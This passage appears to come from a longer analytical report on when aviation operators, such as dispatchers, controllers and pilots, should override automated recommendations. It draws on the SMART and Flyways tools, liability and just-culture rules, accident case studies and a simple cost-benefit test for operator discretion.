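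Both men had reasons to tell a success story, and neither was a dispatcher using the program. The savings Alaska Airlines reports also seem inconsistent. It says it saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year, but a Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons is only about 1,250 hours of flying. The fuel figure is more plausible because it is close to the 1.2 million gallons the airline reported for an earlier year. By then the program was finding improvements for 55% of flights, but the airline did not say how many of those improvements dispatchers accepted.

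### Who can refuse a recommendation from SMART

The FAA's planning system, SMART, comes from the same company as Flyways, but its recommendations go through more people before they affect aircraft. A dispatcher who rejects a Flyways route can file another, while a controller may see a SMART recommendation only after several other people have approved it.

SMART is part of an $875 million contract that also includes Flow Management Data and Services, a new data system for the FAA's command center in Virginia. SMART recommends changes to schedules, departure times and routes, mostly before aircraft leave the ground. When the FAA awarded the contract in June 2026, it expected the two systems to help it deal with delays from days to months in advance.

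General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026) reports that officials at SMART's launch in September described planning hours, days and weeks ahead. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the program also updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change through the day.

Specialists send scheduling recommendations to the command center, which forwards them to air traffic facilities for local leaders to consider, according to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. The FAA said at the launch that its staff review every recommendation and that local leaders may accept or decline it.

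Other accounts say that controllers decide. WFTV reported that the FAA has said controllers make the final decision, and *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that they could heed or ignore the recommendations. The accounts are consistent only if they refer to different decisions. For example, if a facility's leaders accept a plan that sends 16 aircraft through a sector instead of 12, the controller can still turn or slow any of the 16 to keep them apart, but may have had no say in whether the extra four should come.

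Twenty-five members of Congress asked the FAA on October 9 whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a suggestion after their facility's leaders had accepted it. They also asked how the agency recorded and evaluated such decisions. Under their 2009 contract, controllers who had a professional disagreement with the agency's instructions had to comply, and the agency took responsibility. A plan that local leaders had approved could count as such an instruction, in which case controllers would have to follow it.

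The FAA's launch statement and fact sheet do not explain how to decline a recommendation, what reasons are acceptable or where to record the decision. Airways Magazine also found no criteria for accepting or rejecting one. Without a record of refusals and their reasons, the FAA would find it hard to tell whether local leaders were exercising judgement or approving everything.

The controllers' union complained that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). This complaint does not contradict the agency's assurance that controllers have the final say. But if controllers had taken part in the design, they could have asked for a clear way to object.

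Days before the launch, airlines also could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to a Politico report repeated in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026). Their trade association had welcomed the program in June.

In mid-September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). Within two months, the FAA was extending SMART to all 22 en route centers, even though lawmakers had asked for a pause (Pope, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, 2026). A planning tool that people can decline is less dangerous to introduce quickly than one that directs aircraft, but the fast rollout left little time to settle who could decline it.

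### Liability for following or refusing advice

A controller who rejects a computer's advice may worry about having to defend that choice in court. IFATCA expects that a controller who rejects advice they are convinced is wrong, and then loses separation between two aircraft, would almost certainly bear the liability. This is a prediction, not a count of court cases, but controllers who share it have a reason to follow advice they doubt.

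Suppose a controller's own plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the computer's has a 2 in 10,000 chance. If the controller is always blamed when their own plan fails, but only a third of the time when the computer's plan fails, their chance of being blamed is 1 in 10,000 with their own plan and about 0.67 in 10,000 with the computer's. The controller is therefore less likely to be blamed if they follow the computer, even though its plan is more dangerous for the passengers.

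Liability can also discourage people from following unusual advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that American doctors are safest legally when they keep to the accepted standard of care, which gives them a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. The pressure depends on what counts as normal practice. Pilots who refuse to follow TCAS have to defend the decision because following it is the norm, whereas the norm for dispatchers with a new route program may still be to use their own plan.

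IFATCA wants a controller's responsibility to decrease as automation increases and the controller's ability to intervene declines. Its policy is that controllers should not be responsible when an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation, or for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. Until liability is settled, it thinks controllers should be free not to use AI tools.

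The principle is fair to a controller who had five seconds to veto an instruction, but it is harder to apply to one who had several minutes and did not look. Reducing that controller's responsibility could weaken the motive to check, and someone else, such as the manufacturer or the air traffic organisation, would have to take it on. IFATCA acknowledges that national law ultimately decides who is liable.

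Courts sometimes punish people other than the one who overrode the machine. After the near-collision over Japan in 2001, prosecutors charged the trainee controller and the supervisor, but not the 747 captain who had flown against the TCAS command. A Tokyo court acquitted both in 2006, an appeal court convicted them in 2008, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld their suspended prison sentences in 2010. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, for their part in the conditions on the night of the Überlingen collision.

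### What "just culture" protects

Aviation safety depends on people reporting their own mistakes, which they are unlikely to do if their employer punishes them for it. The industry's compromise is called "just culture". A 2014 European regulation on reporting safety incidents defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

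The regulation bars employers from using a safety report against the person who made it or the people it mentions, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. This could protect a dispatcher who reports having rejected a route that turned out to be safe. But a manager who learns of the rejection from the fuel records can act against the dispatcher without using the report, and the protection is much weaker if the airline just gives the dispatcher worse shifts.

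Rules that protect people from government penalties suit overrides less well. Under the same regulation, and subject to national criminal law, European governments may not bring proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" infringements that they learn of only through these reports. In the United States, the FAA waives penalties for some violations that people promptly report to a NASA-run system, but only if the violation was inadvertent. An override is deliberate, so a pilot who breaks a rule by overriding, for example by refusing a TCAS command because the other aircraft is in sight, may have less protection than one who broke the same rule by accident.

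Most overrides break no rule, so operators mainly need protection from their employers. A 2000 US law bars airlines from retaliating against employees who report suspected violations of air safety rules. A dispatcher who rejects a recommended route because it would be illegal has a much stronger claim under that law than one who rejects a route they consider lawful but wasteful.

IFATCA argues that terms such as "honest error", "gross negligence" and "wilful violation" need new definitions for work with AI. A controller might, for example, reject the software's advice because a pilot has just reported a problem that the software has no data on. If the advice is right 99% of the time, somebody looking only at that percentage might call the refusal reckless, even though the controller knew that this case was an exception.

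The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots' unions, and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, support just culture and oppose the use of safety investigations to prosecute pilots. They have also campaigned together against flying airliners with a single pilot, arguing that automation cannot replace a second person who shares the work and checks decisions. Both have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but their argument is still relevant to overrides because a captain who doubts the automation can ask a colleague who has been watching the same instruments.

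### The employer's case for limiting discretion

An airline may restrict overrides even if it trusts its staff. If dispatchers treat the same forecast differently, the airline cannot easily predict how much fuel it will need or when aircraft will reach their gates. Standard procedures also help people catch mistakes, since a copilot can notice a departure from the usual procedure only if a usual procedure exists.

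Limiting operators' discretion reduces scattered errors but can make a single error widespread. If 50 dispatchers all have to follow one program with a bad forecast, every flight on that route may encounter the storm, whereas some dispatchers would probably avoid it if each made their own assessment.

Employers also have to consider flights that the operator cannot see. According to Travel Weekly, Flyways examines how a plan for one Alaska flight would affect the airline's others. Suppose aircraft are passing through a gap between storms at the maximum rate of one every three minutes. A dispatcher moves a flight into the queue ahead of ten others and saves it 15 minutes. Each of the ten then arrives three minutes later, for a total loss of 30 minutes. The dispatcher's own figures improve even though the network loses 15 minutes overall.

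The argument is strongest where there is evidence that overrides do worse than the advice. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that gave managers test results for job applicants. Managers who overrode the results more often made hires who left sooner than other managers' hires did. Those managers may have faced harder choices, though, and hiring allows far more time than dispatching.

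Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) tested discretion more directly, in an experiment at a car parts retailer. Letting staff override a program's decisions about which products to stock reduced profitability by about 6% overall. But overrides improved results for newer products with growing sales, where the program had less history to learn from. An airline with similar evidence would do better to restrict overrides on familiar routes and allow them in unusual conditions than to restrict them everywhere. Alaska's published fuel savings do not show what happened on flights where dispatchers rejected the advice, so they are not enough to determine where overrides should be restricted.

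Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests a reason for employers to step in less often. A subordinate whose boss often steps in has less reason to gather information, because it is less likely to affect the decision. Dispatchers whose managers reverse most of their refusals may likewise stop examining the recommendations closely. The airline would then have fewer mistaken overrides, but its dispatchers would be less likely to notice when the program was wrong.

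Overrides that concern efficiency are hard to separate in practice from safety decisions, although the FAA's guidance implies that employers could limit the former and leave the latter alone. A detour around a possible storm uses more fuel and reduces risk, and a manager who calls it excessive caution may be judging both. On Flight 261, the dispatcher told the captain that the airline would land in Los Angeles for safety reasons and, in the same reply, told him how long the delay would be.

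## What accidents and incidents show about whether overriding helps

An employer that restricts overrides is assuming that they cause more harm than they prevent. Accidents can support or contradict this assumption. At Überlingen, a crew died after overriding a correct TCAS command, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed a wrong classification. The table sorts events by whether the automated recommendation was correct and whether the operator followed it.

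| | Operator followed | Operator overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | King Air emergency landing, Colorado, 2025 | Sukhoi Superjet, Mount Salak, 2012 |
| Machine wrong | Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, Amsterdam, 2009 | The same Turkish aircraft at London and Damascus on the two previous days |

"Followed" here includes both operators who agreed with the machine and those who did not notice what it was doing, because investigators often cannot tell the two apart.

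### Mount Salak, May 2012

On May 9, 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta hit a ridge of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. Its terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds earlier, and the captain had switched it off. According to the National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the captain, a test pilot with more than 10,000 flight hours, had supervised the system's certification tests and taken part in nine of the test flights.

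The system projects the aircraft's path up to two minutes ahead and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The pilots had little other information about the terrain, because their chart showed only limited detail and cloud probably hid the mountain. The controller, believing that the aircraft was a military jet, had let them descend to 6,000 feet, below the sector's minimum of 6,900 feet. The low-altitude warning on the controller's radar did not work around Mount Salak because nobody had entered the terrain data for that area.

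Two minutes before the warning, the captain had shown the terrain display to a potential customer sitting in the cockpit. The aircraft was circling and at that moment pointed northeast, over flat land. The captain remarked that terrain was no problem, and the guest agreed: "Ya, it's flat." They then discussed fuel consumption. Meanwhile, the aircraft reached the last heading the captain had selected, stopped turning and flew towards the mountain. The pilots may have thought it was still circling.

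| Seconds after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2–8 | "Avoid terrain", six times; the copilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain switches off the warnings and suggests a database problem |
| 24 | Last moment when a recovery could have worked, according to simulator tests |
| 31 | A landing-gear warning sounds because the aircraft is so close to the ground |
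| 38 | Impact |

The captain had 14 seconds to reconsider after switching off the warnings, but the same switches had also removed the best evidence that the decision was wrong, the red terrain symbols on both pilots' displays.

Under the system's manual, pilots could switch off these warnings if they doubted their reliability, but they were also required to act immediately on a red warning. A database error was possible. The captain's expertise may even have made a technical explanation come to mind more easily, though a few words on a recording are weak evidence for that. The captain could have climbed and turned away first, then questioned the database. If the database had been wrong, the flight would have lost a few minutes and there might have been some embarrassment in front of a customer.

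### Three approaches with the same faulty altimeter

The automatic throttle on a Boeing 737-800 normally takes its height reading from the left of two radio altimeters, which bounce radio signals off the ground. When the reading is below 27 feet and the flaps are set for landing, the automatic throttle closes the throttles for touchdown. In February 2009, the left altimeter on one Turkish Airlines 737 gave negative heights in flight without marking them as faulty. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes three approaches, on consecutive days, in which the throttles closed far too early.

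At London Heathrow on February 23, both autopilots disconnected as the aircraft descended through 500 feet, and the throttles closed. Four seconds later, the crew switched off the automatic throttle and pushed the levers forward by hand, and they landed safely.

At Damascus the next day, the throttles closed at about 2,500 feet. The aircraft was flying at 209 knots, well above its selected speed of 155, so the low thrust did no harm at first. The speed eventually fell 16 knots below the selected value, and the crew switched off the automatic throttle 94 seconds after the problem began. They then switched it back on. When it closed the throttles again ten seconds later, they switched it off within two seconds and landed by hand.

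On February 25, the same aircraft approached Amsterdam as Flight 1951 with 135 people on board. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was flying, while a third pilot observed. The controller had turned them towards the runway at such a short distance that they had to descend onto the normal approach path from above. The crew would have expected closed throttles during that descent.

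The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which gave the correct height. It kept the aircraft on the approach path by raising the nose as the speed fell, until the stall warning sounded at 460 feet. The first officer immediately pushed the control column and the throttles forward. But the captain took over, and the automatic throttle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back. The captain switched it off without adding thrust. When the crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots.

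In simulator tests, pilots could recover with normal technique if they acted within about five seconds of the warning. The first officer reacted in time but overpowered the automatic throttle without disconnecting it, so it undid the correction.

The three crews faced the same fault but had different signs of it. At Heathrow, the autopilots disconnected, which alerted the crew, whereas at Amsterdam an autopilot with good data hid the loss of speed. The Amsterdam crew knew that the altimeter was wrong, since the third pilot had mentioned it, but neither their manuals nor their training explained how a faulty altimeter could affect the throttles. They were also still working through the landing checklist. It would be misleading to say that they considered the automatic throttle's action and decided to trust it.

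The airline had a rule that could have saved the crew even if they didn't diagnose the problem correctly. In poor visibility, crews had to abandon the approach if they had not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet. This crew called out 1,000 feet and continued the approach.

In both the Mount Salak and Amsterdam accidents, the safer action had little downside, even though the accidents seem to support opposite conclusions about trusting automation. Little is lost by climbing unnecessarily or by flying an approach with a hand on the throttles. A pilot who takes such a precaution first can work out later whether the automation was right.

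### The King Air that landed itself

The King Air landing near Denver in December 2025 counts as a case where the machine was right and the operator followed it, but only by the account of the company that managed the aircraft. Early reports, which the company later corrected, said that the pilot was incapacitated, as Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) records. If that had been true, nobody would have decided whether to follow the system. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA said it was investigating.

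Even if the company's account is correct, an analyst could classify the system as right because it landed the aircraft safely, or as wrong because it announced that the pilots were incapacitated when they were not.

The safe landing also does not show that leaving the system on was better than cancelling it. Two conscious pilots on oxygen might have landed just as safely or made a mistake in the cloud and ice. The same uncertainty applies to every uneventful flight on which an operator accepts good advice, and very few of those flights get any attention. This one made the news because, according to Garmin, it was the first time the company's system had landed an aircraft in an emergency (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025).

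### Washington, January 2025: a command that never came

An operator cannot follow or override a command that the machine does not issue. On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 approaching Washington's Reagan airport at night collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) mainly blames the FAA, for putting a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and ignoring warnings about the danger, and the air traffic system, for relying heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It lists the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor.

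The airliner's TCAS was working and announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. The aircraft was then 448 feet above the ground. TCAS issues no resolution advisories (RAs) below about 1,000 feet, partly because a command to descend could be dangerous so close to the ground.

The announcement told the pilots to look for another aircraft but not where to look. FAA guidance, which PSA had adopted, prohibited crews from manoeuvring on such an advisory alone (NTSB, 2026). The pilots also could not hear the helicopter's crew, who were speaking to the controller on another frequency. The PSA pilots did not discuss the advisory, and they pulled the nose up sharply only about a second before impact.

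The controller received a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision and told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the airliner. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch at the same moment, which blocked most of the instruction.

The NTSB simulated the encounter with a version of ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, that could issue commands at lower altitudes. The airliner's crew would have received a command, and the risk of a collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a version still under development cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half without changing the airliner's altitude limit, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026).

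A count of how often pilots follow or override TCAS would omit this collision, because TCAS issued no command. Its designers had ruled one out years earlier, when they chose the altitude below which TCAS gives no commands. Lowering that limit would produce more commands, some lifesaving and others needless or even dangerous. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study a lower limit and to require it on existing aircraft only if it proves safe.

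### A test for whether discretion pays

The benefit of letting operators override a machine depends on how often it is wrong and how well they can tell. Let:

- *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong
- *h* be the share of wrong recommendations that the operator corrects
- *f* be the share of right recommendations that the operator wrongly overrides

Compared with always following the machine, discretion prevents errors in *p* × *h* of all cases and causes them in (1 − *p*) × *f*. If every error does equal harm, discretion helps only if:

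*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the operator corrects 80% of its errors but also overrides 2% of its good recommendations. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and the operator corrects 80 of them. The operator also wrongly overrides 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so overriding raises the total number of errors from 100 to 218.

Dividing both sides of the test by *p* × *f* shows that the ratio *h*/*f* has to exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 when the machine is wrong 1% of the time. The operator in this example is only 40 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and so fails the test. If the software improves until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the ratio has to exceed 999. Better software therefore makes discretion harder to justify even if the operator's judgement stays the same, and that judgement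 may get worse if errors become too rare to practise on.

When the machine is less accurate, operators need much less skill at spotting its errors for their overrides to help. About 45% of the American conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were false. At that rate, a controller who is only 1.3 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one does more good than harm by dismissing alerts, as long as following a false alert is as harmful as dismissing a true one.

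They rarely do. Let *W* be the harm from following a wrong recommendation and *M* the harm from overriding a right one. Discretion then helps if:

*p* × *h* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

With the same rates as before, overriding breaks even when following a wrong recommendation is about 2.5 times as harmful as overriding a right one. The table uses the earlier storm example, in which meeting the storm is 50 times as bad as a detour, and an invented figure for terrain warnings.

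| Decision | Harm from following wrong advice | Harm from overriding right advice | Harm prevented per 10,000 cases | Harm caused per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harms | 1 | 1 | 80 | 198 |
| Recommended route near a storm | 50 | 1 | 4,000 | 198 |
| Terrain warning | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 198,000 |

An operator whose judgement is equally good in both cases should be free to reject the route but not the terrain warning. On these figures, discretion over terrain warnings would be justified only if the operator overrode fewer than about 8 correct warnings in a million. This is a good argument for requiring pilots to respond to terrain warnings before investigating them.

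Overriding can work well in a smaller group of cases even if it does harm on average. Suppose that in 100 of the 10,000 cases, the operator has information the software lacks, such as a pilot's report of turbulence, and the software is wrong in half of them. If the operator corrects 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides 5 of the 50 correct recommendations, overriding only in these cases prevents 35 more errors than it causes. Discretion over all 10,000 cases caused 118 more errors than it prevented, counting all errors as equally harmful. To limit overrides to such cases, the employer has to be able to describe them in advance, and operators have to recognise them under pressure.

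After the crash at Amsterdam, Boeing and the Dutch Safety Board disagreed over whether to extend a rule about faulty radio altimeters. Since 2004, a Boeing manual had told crews that if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, they should not use the autopilot or automatic throttle associated with it for the approach and landing. The Board asked whether the same should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing objected that a checklist requires a failure the crew can readily identify, and that the extended rule would unnecessarily take away useful functions.

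The second objection concerns the harm needless overrides could do. On the aircraft that crashed, the two altimeters disagreed on 148 of the last 1,143 flights, so crews would have flown without the automatic throttle on at most 13% of approaches. That would have meant more work and perhaps more small speed errors, but this seems acceptable if it removes a cause of crashes. Boeing's first objection is stronger, because the altimeter did not flag its reading as faulty, and pilots could follow the rule only when they noticed the disagreement. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the advice but thought that Boeing should still have told pilots about the danger in 2004.

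### Why accident files cannot supply the numbers

The crews at Heathrow and Damascus did not report their automatic throttle problems, because the faults did not recur on the return flight or mechanics could not reproduce them on the ground. Investigators learned of both only from the flight recorder of the aircraft that later crashed. If the Amsterdam crew had reacted a few seconds sooner, probably nobody would have known about any of the three problems.

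The Dutch Safety Board also found that pilots had reported only a few of the altimeter errors on the 148 flights. Turkish Airlines' cockpit crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters or the throttles closing early. At another airline, pilots reported four approaches on which a false altimeter reading had disconnected the autopilots of the same aircraft. When the airline searched its recorded data after the Amsterdam crash, it found another 17 comparable incidents, so pilots had reported about one in five. The airline suspected that the other crews had not noticed the false readings.

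Missing reports can make a machine seem safer than it is. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two cases from the previous year in which the throttles had closed too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and found no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. The following year it reached the same conclusion about a 737 whose nose had risen too early, at 2,400 feet, and whose crew had disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. In the test's terms, Boeing was relying on a high *h* to make up for the machine's errors. But its evidence came largely from crews who had noticed the problem and reported it. In 2008, when the worldwide fleet of these 737s flew about 8 million hours, Boeing received only two reports of the throttles closing early. In February 2009, the throttles on one aircraft closed early on two consecutive days, and neither crew reported it.

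Even perfect accident investigations would leave out the successes. Suppose two programs each make 10,000 recommendations, and one in ten uncorrected errors leads to an incident serious enough to investigate.

| Outcome | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and corrected | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong and followed | 100 | 100 |
| Right and overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Right and followed | 9,400 | 9,780 |
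| Incidents investigated | 20 | 20 |

Investigators would find ten incidents after a missed override and ten after a mistaken one in each program. Yet operator discretion prevents four times as many errors as it causes with program A, while with program B it causes five times as many as it prevents. This difference comes entirely from recommendations that caused no incident.

Hindsight also affects judgments about who was right. At Damascus, an investigator who knows about the altimeter can judge the automatic throttle wrong from the moment it closed the throttles. But the crew saw an aircraft flying 54 knots too fast, and for over a minute it made sense for the engines to be at idle. In other cases, even the outcome does not show who was right. If a crew refuse a TCAS command and the other aircraft passes half a mile away, the command may have been needless, or the crew may have been lucky.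 Analysts can reduce hindsight bias by judging each recommendation on what could be known when it appeared, but they will not always agree.

### What trials and flight data can measure

The Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts came closer to measuring these quantities because the researchers counted every flagged call and knew which patients had an arrest. About 88% of the alerts call-takers saw were false, which is an estimate of *p*. Call-takers failed to recognise 7% of the correctly flagged arrests. This is an upper limit on *f*, because some of those misses may not have been overrides. The published totals don't include how often call-takers followed a false alert, so *h* remains unknown.

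The estimate that pilots deliberately override about 8% of TCAS RAs does not give *f* either, because it includes both defensible refusals and mistaken ones. Crews corrected three of the 737's four throttle closures in time, including both at Damascus. Using these counts to estimate *h* would be misleading, since investigators examined that aircraft only because it had crashed.

Routine flight data avoid that bias. An airline could search every approach for times when the two radio altimeters disagreed and the throttles closed early, then measure how soon the crew intervened. The comparison would show that the machine was wrong without relying on a pilot's report or the outcome of the flight. Turkish Airlines already recorded this information but did not use it as a main source for maintenance. Route and crew recommendations are harder to check this way because nothing records what would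 have happened under the rejected plan.

Recorded data also leave out the crew's reasons, so someone still has to ask the crew. In the United States, airlines must report certain resolution advisories (RAs) to the NTSB, which can investigate them individually. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2011 that these investigations seemed to reduce some collision risks quickly, though sometimes only locally, while large-scale analysis of shared data could take years.
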